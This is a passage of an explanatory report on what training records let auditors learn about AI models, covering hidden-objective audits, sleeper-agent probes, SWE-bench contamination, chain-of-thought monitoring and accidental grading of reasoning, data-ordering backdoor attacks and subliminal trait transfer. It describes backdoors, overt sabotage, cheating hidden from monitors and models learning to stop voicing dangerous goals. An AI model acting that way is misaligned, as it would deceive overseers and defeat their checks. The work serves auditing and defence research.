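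If one customer in 100 is malicious, a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1% mean that only about 36% of the alarms are real. A company could use such alarms to choose which models a person should examine, but not to reject customers automatically.

The study compares test results with and without the training data. None of the agents could inspect the models' internals, so we can't tell how much the data would help an auditor who also has the weights. Egler and colleagues took the idea from Anthropic's blind auditing game, in which the model was certain to have a hidden objective, so false alarms were not an issue.

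Access to a model's internals doesn't reliably make up for missing training data. Anthropic's *AuditBench* tested an auditing agent with 13 combinations of tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The best tools used another model to write varied prompts. Tools for inspecting internal signals helped mainly with models that were easier to audit, and the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion even when a tool gave it accurate evidence.

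Auditors may not need the training record to find behaviour that a model makes no attempt to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic openly. The audit flagged neither of the two harmless models, but a method that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would do the same a quarter of the time.

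### The way a behaviour was trained in

An early success suggested that auditors might not need the training record even to find hidden backdoors. In 2024, Anthropic built *probes*, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal signals, for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers made the probes from pairs of generic statements, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

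The probes had an *AUROC* above 99%. Given one input on which the model is about to misbehave and one on which it isn't, the probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could raise an alarm while the model is in use. An auditor can't use it to find the trigger in advance, because it responds only once the model receives an input that sets off the behaviour.

Artificial test models like these may be unusually easy to inspect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. If inspection depended only on how strong a habit was, it should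 have worked about equally well on models with the same habit, whatever their training method.

It didn't. One inspection tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal signals. It identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when a new model had picked up the habit by training on the answers of one of these models. It was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the developer's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, a method they consider more realistic than the usual ones.

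Comparing a model with a reference model generally made the habits easier to find, which agrees with what Minder and colleagues found. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, although they had found that it hid the traces. All the models had only about a billion weights, and the habits were much simpler than deception, so the percentages probably don't carry over to large models.

These results suggest that a training record could also help an auditor decide how much a failed search means. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden habit, and the auditor's tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 41.1% of such habits, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 6.1%. If it finds only 16.3%, the probability falls only to 8.5%. To choose between these figures, the auditor would need to know how the model was trained. Even that may not be enough for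 now, because the training methods that made one habit hard to find often didn't do the same for another habit or another kind of model.

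## What a passed test shows when the model was trained on it

The significance of a passed test, like that of a failed search, can depend on how the developer trained the model. Suppose a buyer compares two models that each solved 90 of the same 100 programming tasks. The first developer trained its model on these tasks and their solutions, while the second kept them out of the training data. Most buyers would put more trust in the second model. But if the two models turned out to have identical weights, they would do equally well on every new task, so it seems odd that their histories would affect anyone's confidence in them.

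### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science similarly dispute whether data support a theory less if the theory was built to fit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers called a theory's consequence a *prediction* if nobody had verified it when the theory was new, and an *accommodation* if somebody had. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. *Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction Over Accommodation* (Collins, 1994) recounts that the philosopher Imre Lakatos even claimed that a research programme can replace its rival only by making correct novel predictions.

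Collins rejects the idea that prediction has special value, and *Prediction and accommodation revisited* denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. This position is appealing because if two scientists write down the same equation, one before an experiment and one after it, the results can hardly support one copy more than the other.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory so closely to the data that it also fits their accidental errors. Suppose the true relation is $y = x$, and slightly inaccurate measurements at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ give 0, 1.2, 1.8 and 3. The line $y = x$ misses two of these points by 0.2. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, can pass through all four points exactly, but it then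 gives 6 at $x = 4$ and 12 at $x = 5$, instead of 4 and 5. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when its users don't guard against overfitting. We have more reason to ask how someone arrived at a formula when we know only that it fits the data, because if we could see both the curve and the data, we could recognise the danger without knowing which came first.

Predictivists can also argue that a successful prediction is evidence about the method that produced the theory. Suppose a reliable method produces theories that correctly predict a new experiment's result 90% of the time, an unreliable one does so 20% of the time, and we initially think a scientist's method has a 50% chance of being reliable. If the scientist's theory predicts the result correctly, that probability rises to 82%. If the scientist instead adjusted the theory until it fitted the result, it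 would have fitted under either method, so the probability stays at 50%. Some predictivists think prediction keeps this advantage over adjustment even for people who fully understand the theory and all the evidence for it.

That stronger claim could be true of scientific theories without being true of trained models. Even a complete understanding of a theory of comets doesn't tell us whether the next comet will behave as the theory predicts. But complete knowledge of a model's weights does tell us how it will answer a new programming task, and we can check whether the answer is correct. (Forecasting is different. If a model predicts next year's grain price, the weights fix its prediction but not the price, and the training data may contain facts about the harvest that the model failed to learn.)

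### What a score leaves open

A buyer usually knows a model's test score but doesn't have complete knowledge of its weights. In that case, the training history can still be informative, as it was after the supplier's model passed its test.

Suppose half of all models are skilled and solve 80% of new tasks, and the other half are unskilled and solve 20%. If the test tasks weren't in the training data, skilled models pass the test 90% of the time and unskilled ones 5% of the time. If the tasks and their solutions were in the training data, skilled models pass 99% of the time, and unskilled ones pass 95% of the time by repeating memorised solutions. The table shows what a buyer should conclude from a pass in each case.

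| What the buyer knows about the training data | Probability that the model is skilled | Expected success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks were not in it | 95% | 77% |
| The test tasks were in it | 51% | 51% |
| There was a 30% chance that the tasks were in it | 74% | 65% |

The buyer expected 50% success on new tasks before the test, so they learn almost nothing from a pass by a model that trained on the answers. In the last case, a pass also raises the probability that the tasks were in the training data from 30% to 47%, because unskilled models rarely pass unless they have seen the tasks.

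This also explains the puzzle about the two models with identical weights. A buyer who doesn't know they are identical can reasonably think one has a 95% chance of being skilled and the other 51%. The buyer should raise the lower figure to about 95% after learning that the files match, because the model that never saw the solutions is unlikely to have memorised them, and the other model is identical to it. So the view that only the weights matter is consistent with the view that a clean test is better evidence.

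The buyer can also replace the missing record with a new test. If the model trained on the answers solves three out of four new tasks, the probability that it is skilled rises from 51% to 94%. But the tasks must be new to the model, and the buyer may need the training record to check this, unless somebody wrote the tasks after training ended or kept them private.

Developers can undermine a test without training on its answers. Suppose a developer trains 20 models by the same method, which makes either all of them skilled or none of them, and announces only that one passed the test. If none of the models is skilled and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is still 64%. The announcement therefore raises the probability that the models are skilled from 50% to only 61%. If the record shows that the other 19 failed, the method almost certainly doesn't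 work.

Data used in training can sometimes provide a fair test. The training program measures the model's error on each minibatch before it uses that minibatch to adjust the weights. If a run uses every example only once and the data contain no duplicates, each error shows how well the model predicted examples it hadn't yet seen, although it tests an earlier version of the weights than the final one. Errors measured on the same examples after the update don't provide this test, because the model has already been trained on them.

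### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers used to compare their most capable models. Each task comes from a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. Since the projects are public and many developers train on public code, a model may have seen the human programmer's fix. Researchers call this kind of exposure *contamination*.

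OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that found evidence of contamination in every frontier model tested. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. It could see the human-written fix and had up to 15 attempts to get the other model to reproduce details of the task. A separate model judged how much the answers revealed, and for the clearest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

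This is a simple form of *membership inference*, testing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the repair. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact repair from a short piece of the description. The published example for Claude is weaker evidence. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the repair deleted, but these were in the project before the repair, so any model taking the test would have received them. The quotation shows that Claude had memorised part of the project, but not necessarily that it had been trained on the solution.

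The audit also found that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required programming details that the description didn't require, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

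Because of these faults, passing some tests is evidence of contamination. One task in Django, a popular web framework, can be passed only by adding a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. Suppose a programmer who had never seen the fix would choose this name once in 50 attempts, while a model that had seen it would remember the name half the time. A pass would then make the odds that the model had seen the fix 25 times higher. GPT-5.2 solved this task and 30 others that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for this one, it recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

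Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination on this scale could raise a score by about as much as six months of reported progress. But OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 remembered the solutions to all 31 tasks, or estimate how much contamination raised each model's score. The 59.4% also applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3, which makes it about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that passed every other task would score about 84%, so a score well above that would be a reason to look for contamination.

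A training record could help more than these interviews with the models. The interviews can establish that a model saw a solution, but a model that fails to repeat one may still have seen it and may still benefit from it. A developer that knew which repairs were in the training data could compare the model's scores on tasks it had seen with its scores on tasks it hadn't, after allowing for differences in difficulty.

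OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. Keeping a test's answers out of training makes the test fairer, but doesn't stop it from rejecting correct answers.

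### Safety tests and written reasoning

Training on a safety test can also produce good results for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin would have exposed the mistake, but testing the agent on more levels of the same kind would not.

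A developer could train a model on the same blackmail scenarios it uses as a safety test. A perfect score might then mean that the model had learned not to blackmail anyone, or only that it had learned how to respond to those scenarios. To tell the difference, an auditor would need scenarios that differ from those in whatever the model might have learned to recognise, and could use the training record to see which scenarios to avoid.

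Developers also use a model's written chain of thought as evidence about its behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, the cheating is visible in its reasoning in 80% of those cases, and no honest solution looks like cheating. If a monitor finds nothing wrong in the reasoning, the probability that the model cheated falls to 2.2%. If training has rewarded reasoning that looks good, so that only 20% of the cheating is visible, the same result lowers the probability only to 8.2%. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that several parts of training affect how far people can rely on the chain of thought.

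In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a *safety case*, which argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. These graders are models that score its work and so influence the reward. This guideline is a recommendation, so an auditor would still have to check whether a particular training run followed it.

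OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed accidentally exposing models' chains of thought ("CoT") to the reward during reinforcement learning ("RL"). The summary of OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the models through their reasoning, but doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. GPT-5.5 was not affected. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end of its training.

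OpenAI found its lapses by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs. It could do this only because its records of those runs were detailed enough. It then looked for damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that this measure didn't change.

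*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the lapse had caused. The evidence rules out a large effect on the graders, but not a small effect that adds up over a very long training run.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer imagines that the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those episodes and that the grader lowered its reward only then. That would be 15 of every million training episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the general measure would not change. The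 reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the lapse suppressed something this concerning.

An outsider can't judge whether so little pressure could matter without knowing the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The review's guess is that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make 1.5% equal to 150 billion. As with poisoned documents, the share alone can be misleading. OpenAI ran experiments in which grading the reasoning had little effect on several of its properties, and all but one experiment used more affected examples than any released model had. But the review points out that training may change other properties, such as how often a model mentions a dangerous goal, at different speeds.

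Even an accurate record that no grader saw a model's reasoning would not settle how much to trust that reasoning. Developers sometimes train models on text from earlier models, which can pass on a flaw that nobody noticed. Rewards for good final answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning. The review suggests that either could have a larger effect than the small amount of accidental grading, so an auditor would need to know more about the training than whether a grader saw the reasoning.

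Some outsiders will soon be able to examine such records. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will also receive records of interventions during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the claims that Apollo will assess, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, so readers may have to judge a claim about training without seeing all the records that support it.

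## What a list of training data leaves out

A model's final weights depend on its training data and on the order of the examples, the starting weights, the random numbers used in training and the objective. Two models can therefore train on the same data and behave differently. Even if every example looks harmless, an assessor can't conclude from the data alone that the model learned nothing harmful.

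### The order of the examples

In the one-weight model, the same two examples took the weight from 1.0 to 1.52 in one order and to 1.56 in the other. Call the examples A and B, and suppose A comes first. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients at the starting weight $w$, and let $h_B$ be the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weight goes up. After both steps, the weight is approximately

$$w - \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2\, h_B\, g_A$$

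The last term arises because training computes B's gradient after A has moved the weight. If B comes first, this term becomes $\eta^2 h_A g_B$ and the other terms stay the same. In the one-weight model, the other terms sum to 1.6, and the last term is −0.08 in one order and −0.04 in the other. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) gives the general version, with a term like this for every pair of minibatches.

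In a nonlinear model, the order of the training examples can determine whether one of them has any effect. Suppose a model is a single ReLU unit that outputs $\max(0, x + c)$, and training changes only the bias, $c$. The bias starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. Example A has input 3 and correct answer 0, and example B has input 1 and correct answer 5.

| Order | $c$ after the first step | $c$ after the second step | Final output for input 1 |
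|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| B, then A | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If A comes first, the unit outputs 0 for B and passes back no gradient, so the model learns nothing from B, however many times B is repeated. If B comes first, the unit stays active for input 1, and further training on B would keep improving the model's answer.

Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit such effects without altering any example. An image classifier normally reached about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the researchers changed only the order of the batches, it reached 78% to 80%. A text classifier lost almost no accuracy. When they also regrouped the individual images into different batches, image classifiers soon did little better than guessing.

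An ordinary test would reveal such a loss of accuracy, but it might not reveal a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors by filling batches with unaltered examples whose combined effect resembled that of poisoned ones. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. This attack requires choosing examples as well as ordering them. A list of the dataset would look clean, but a log of each batch's contents might show the unusual selection.

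An honest developer usually shuffles the data at random, so an auditor who has the seed and the shuffling program can recompute the order. The auditor also needs to know where the random numbers came from, because a trainer can plant a backdoor just by choosing them.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. This is called *distillation*. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait, and they named the effect *subliminal learning*.

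In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on what is left. The student never sees the instruction about owls. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that students trained this way in Cloud and colleagues' experiment named the owl as their favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students. Students can acquire violent tendencies in the same way, from data with no references to violence.

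A replication by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found an even larger effect for one trait. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered lists of numbers, and each control student trained on the same quantity from a teacher without special instructions. When the teacher's instructions were to love Donald Trump, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

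The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a panda-loving teacher from the control lists, but its AUROC was only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. An auditor reading the lists one by one would have no reason to object to any of them.

### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 1. It answers a number prompt with $a + b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $a$ to 2, so the teacher now answers the number prompt with 3 instead of 2. The student starts from the original weights and takes one step towards the answer 3, with a learning rate of 0.5. Both its weights rise to 1.5, so it now gives the teacher's answer to the number prompt, and its liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.5.

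Suppose another model also answers the number prompt with $a + b$, but its liking for owls is $a - b$, because its different starting weights gave $a$ and $b$ different roles. The same training step raises both weights to 1.5 and leaves its liking for owls at 0. So you can't tell from the answer 3 alone whether training on it will produce a model that likes owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in the weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the model's outputs on the number prompts. The change alters the teacher's outputs by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. To see whether it moves in the teacher's direction, we multiply this by $\Delta$:

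$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on its number outputs. So if a single training step on the trait produced the teacher, a small step by the student makes the student more like the teacher in that trait too. In the example, $\Delta$ is (1, 0), the student moves by (0.5, 0.5), and the product is 0.5.

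The theorem guarantees this only near the shared starting weights and does not cover a whole training run, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on small networks with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher was trained to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and was trained only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

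The students recognised 55% of real digits on average, although they had never trained on one. Their updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the students copied the extra outputs just as well as before.

A student with a different base model from its teacher's is a useful control. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters. A student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points at letter counting in one setup and 32.5 in another. A student based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

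### Transfer between different models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, although Cloud and colleagues had found none between models with independent starting weights. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the pre-training data separately in Pythia models with 160 million weights. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the target animal than every control student was, and the median gain among those students.

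| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

More than 5% of the students that shared neither property with their teacher scored above every control, which would rarely happen by chance, so even these teachers passed something on. Sharing starting weights made a large difference here but not in OLMo, a second family of models, where students that shared only the starting weights with their teacher gained no more than students that shared neither property. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained for so long that they also got worse at ordinary language.

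Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The researchers had screened the text for animal references, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names. Leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer. A list of this student's training text would contain ordinary web documents and the student's own continuations, but nothing written by the teacher.

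Subliminal learning is also unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one model, Ministral 8B, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that the effect disappears when they train all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did see it with full fine-tuning, but in a much smaller model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that LoRA strengthens the effect by keeping the student close to its base model. That would fit a theorem that holds only near the starting weights.

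Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only under the standing instructions used in fine-tuning. One group of students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers with Qwen's usual instructions but only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. An auditor who tested the model without those instructions could easily miss the preference.

### Reading the data or testing the weights

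An auditor with the right tools may still find the trait in the data. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. Pythia students trained on these still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, so unusual frequencies can carry much of it. But the auditor would need numbers from an ordinary copy of the teacher for comparison, and couldn't tell from the frequencies alone which animal the teacher preferred.

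*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) approximately recovers the teacher's instructions by automatically searching for text that explains the data. The search succeeds even in cases where the student did not acquire the trait, so this kind of analysis is better evidence about the teacher than about the student.

Testing the student itself can reveal the trait without the training data. One of the 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had learned from number sequences to love cats. When the researchers compared its internal signals with the base model's, the difference pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Amplifying this difference turned a joke about a barista into one about cat lovers. An auditing agent that saw these results described the training objective well enough to earn the top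 grade.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do something similar using only the two models' outputs. For each token $v$ and piece of ordinary text $x$, they calculate

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the score that a model gives the token before converting scores into probabilities, and FT and B mark the fine-tuned and base models. They then count which tokens most often show the largest increases. In a model trained on a cat lover's numbers, these included words related to cats. On models with other kinds of fine-tuning, the method still worked when the researchers had diluted the fine-tuning data with twice as much unrelated text. Dilution of this kind had defeated the earlier method.

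*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides evidence that such differences can cause the behaviour. Removing one direction from the students' internal signals eliminated nearly all of the trait.

An auditor could also ask the student about its favourite animal, with the usual instructions in place. Comparisons with the base model are more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to ask, but we can't tell from one or two cat-loving models how often these comparisons would reveal a subtler trait. They also mean that even a test of the finished weights may depend on one part of the training record, the starting weights.

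### What the record needs to contain

A record that could reveal the problems in this section needs at least the following.

| Part of the record | What an auditor could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned or prohibited examples |
| Order, including the contents of each batch | A harmful arrangement of harmless examples |
| Seeds and the source of the random numbers | A backdoor planted through randomness |
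| Starting weights | A shared ancestor with a teacher, or what fine-tuning changed |
| Teacher models and how they were trained | A trait that unrelated data can pass on |
| Objectives and settings | Whether training encouraged or discouraged what was in the data |
| Checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared, and whether the rest of the record fits the weights |

A list of training data leaves out the training objective, which can reverse the data's effect. Glarou and Jaggi trained their DETER models on medical documents using gradient ascent, which made the models worse at medicine. An auditor who saw only the list might conclude that the training had made them better at it.

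A training log can be detailed enough to replay a run and still not record which model generated the data. Thudi and colleagues describe a log as a series of entries $(w_i, x_i, g_i)$, which hold the checkpoint, the minibatch and the update rule at each step. (Such a log can be forged, because different minibatches can produce the same update.) If a student model was trained on a teacher model's numbers, they are in $x_i$, and anyone can repeat the calculation without knowing which model produced the numbers. But someone who doesn't know the source would have no particular reason to check the student for the teacher's traits.

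The record should include the starting weights as a file, because a description of them may be wrong. The PolyPythias collection includes models that were supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights. Tang and colleagues discovered that these models had not used different seeds for those weights, so the researchers had to retrain two of them for their experiment.

The teacher's name and test results are not enough to judge what a student may have inherited either. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. Teachers whose documents stated the preference at the beginning were about as biased as those whose documents stated it at the end, but they passed on much less of the preference to their students. The amount passed on also depended on which teacher and student checkpoints the researchers used. An auditor would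 therefore also need a training record for the teacher and for any model that wrote the teacher's data.

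## Recovering the training history from the weights

An auditor who has no training record, or doesn't trust the one they received, may try to work out the training history from the weights. Recovering the training data is hardest. It is easier to find out roughly when the model learned something, or which earlier model it came from. It is easiest to test a proposed history, such as a claim that the data included a particular document.

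### Why the weights fit many histories

In general, nobody can recover the exact training data from the weights, because different training histories can produce the same weights. Two minibatches with no examples in common, for instance, can change the weights in the same way if their gradients have the same average.

For pre-training, simple counting leads to the same conclusion. A Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Specifying one token takes 15.6 bits, so specifying any possible training sequence takes about 4.7 trillion bits. A version with 6.9 billion weights of 16 bits each can hold only 110 billion bits, so a huge number of sequences must produce the same weights. Most of these sequences are gibberish that nobody would train on, but even if real text left only one bit of choice per token, specifying the sequence would take 300 billion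 bits, which is still more than the weights can hold.

Size alone doesn't rule out recovering a fine-tuning dataset from a model's weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a very large model can take up two terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than one gigabyte. The weights have room for all of the data, but they may not keep it, because each training step adds up the effects of many examples.

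### Public text that has a similar effect

Morris and colleagues looked for data that would train a model about as well as the original data did. Besides the final weights, their method requires the base model and knowledge of the optimiser and the number of training steps.

The method starts with the difference between the fine-tuned weights, $W_f$, and the base weights, $W_0$. For each piece of public text $x$, it works out how training on $x$ would change the base model, and checks whether this change points towards the fine-tuned model:

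$$\text{score}(x) = -\nabla \ell(x; W_0) \cdot (W_f - W_0)$$

Here $\nabla \ell$ is the list of gradients of the loss on $x$. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient.

Choosing the texts with the highest individual scores works badly, because they tend to resemble each other. Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning changed them by (2, 1). Text A would change them by (1, 0), text B by (0.9, 0.1) and text C by (0, 1). Their scores are 2, 1.9 and 1, so choosing by score would select A and B, which together would change the weights by (1.9, 0.1). A and C would change them by (1, 1), which is closer to the direction of the actual change. Morris and colleagues therefore add texts one at a time and look at the combined effect. They have no checkpoints from partway through fine-tuning, so they repeat the comparison at artificial checkpoints on a straight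 line between the original and fine-tuned models.

In one test, they fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on 10,000 articles from AG News, a dataset of news on four topics. They then had the fine-tuned model assign a topic to each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and selected 1,000 of them. The table shows the base model's accuracy after training on these passages, along with results from the same test on two other datasets.

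| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (good or bad film reviews) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On AG News, even training on the random passages gave 65.6% accuracy, much better than guessing, because the fine-tuned model had supplied their labels. Matching the gradients accounts only for the gain from 65.6% to 80.1%.

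The selected passages are useful substitutes for the original articles, but not close copies. Their distance in meaning from the AG News articles was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and about 0.69 when all the selected passages were replaced with real AG News articles. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on web text and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.31 with random text, 2.30 with selected text and 2.01 with the original. The selected text closed more than three-quarters of the gap between random and original text, although it was almost as far from the original in meaning as random text was (1.329 compared with 1.331).

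An auditor could use such substitutes to get an idea of what the fine-tuning taught. They wouldn't show whether the developer had used a particular patient's records, and they are unlikely to contain a secret trigger that appears nowhere in public text. The method did better when the researchers mixed some of the original data into the pool of public text, so it may help pick out the real data from a list of candidates, provided someone can supply a list that includes it.

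### General descriptions of the data

Some questions need only a rough description of the data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. Like Morris and colleagues, they compare the fine-tuned model with its base model and create artificial checkpoints between the two. In controlled experiments, the average error in the estimated shares was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. The artificial checkpoints worked better than the real ones from the training run, so for this purpose an auditor would need the base model's weights but not the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

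In 2026, researchers also began to give a network's weights to a large language model as text and ask what the network had been trained on. A report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described several successes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. One experiment used the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. Claude could analyse the weights with software but could not run the networks. It answered "English" in all 15 runs and was right in five. Kundu reports that Astra was right in all six of its attempts, though on different networks.

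Claude had estimated that the Python model distinguished about 75 to 100 different characters, against 26 to 38 for the others. The higher count fits program code, but it didn't use this clue. Claude was much better at recognising what the networks compute. In the same 15 runs, it always found the attention head that copies repeated text. Across the study, it also recognised all ten untrained networks, often from the typical size of random starting weights.

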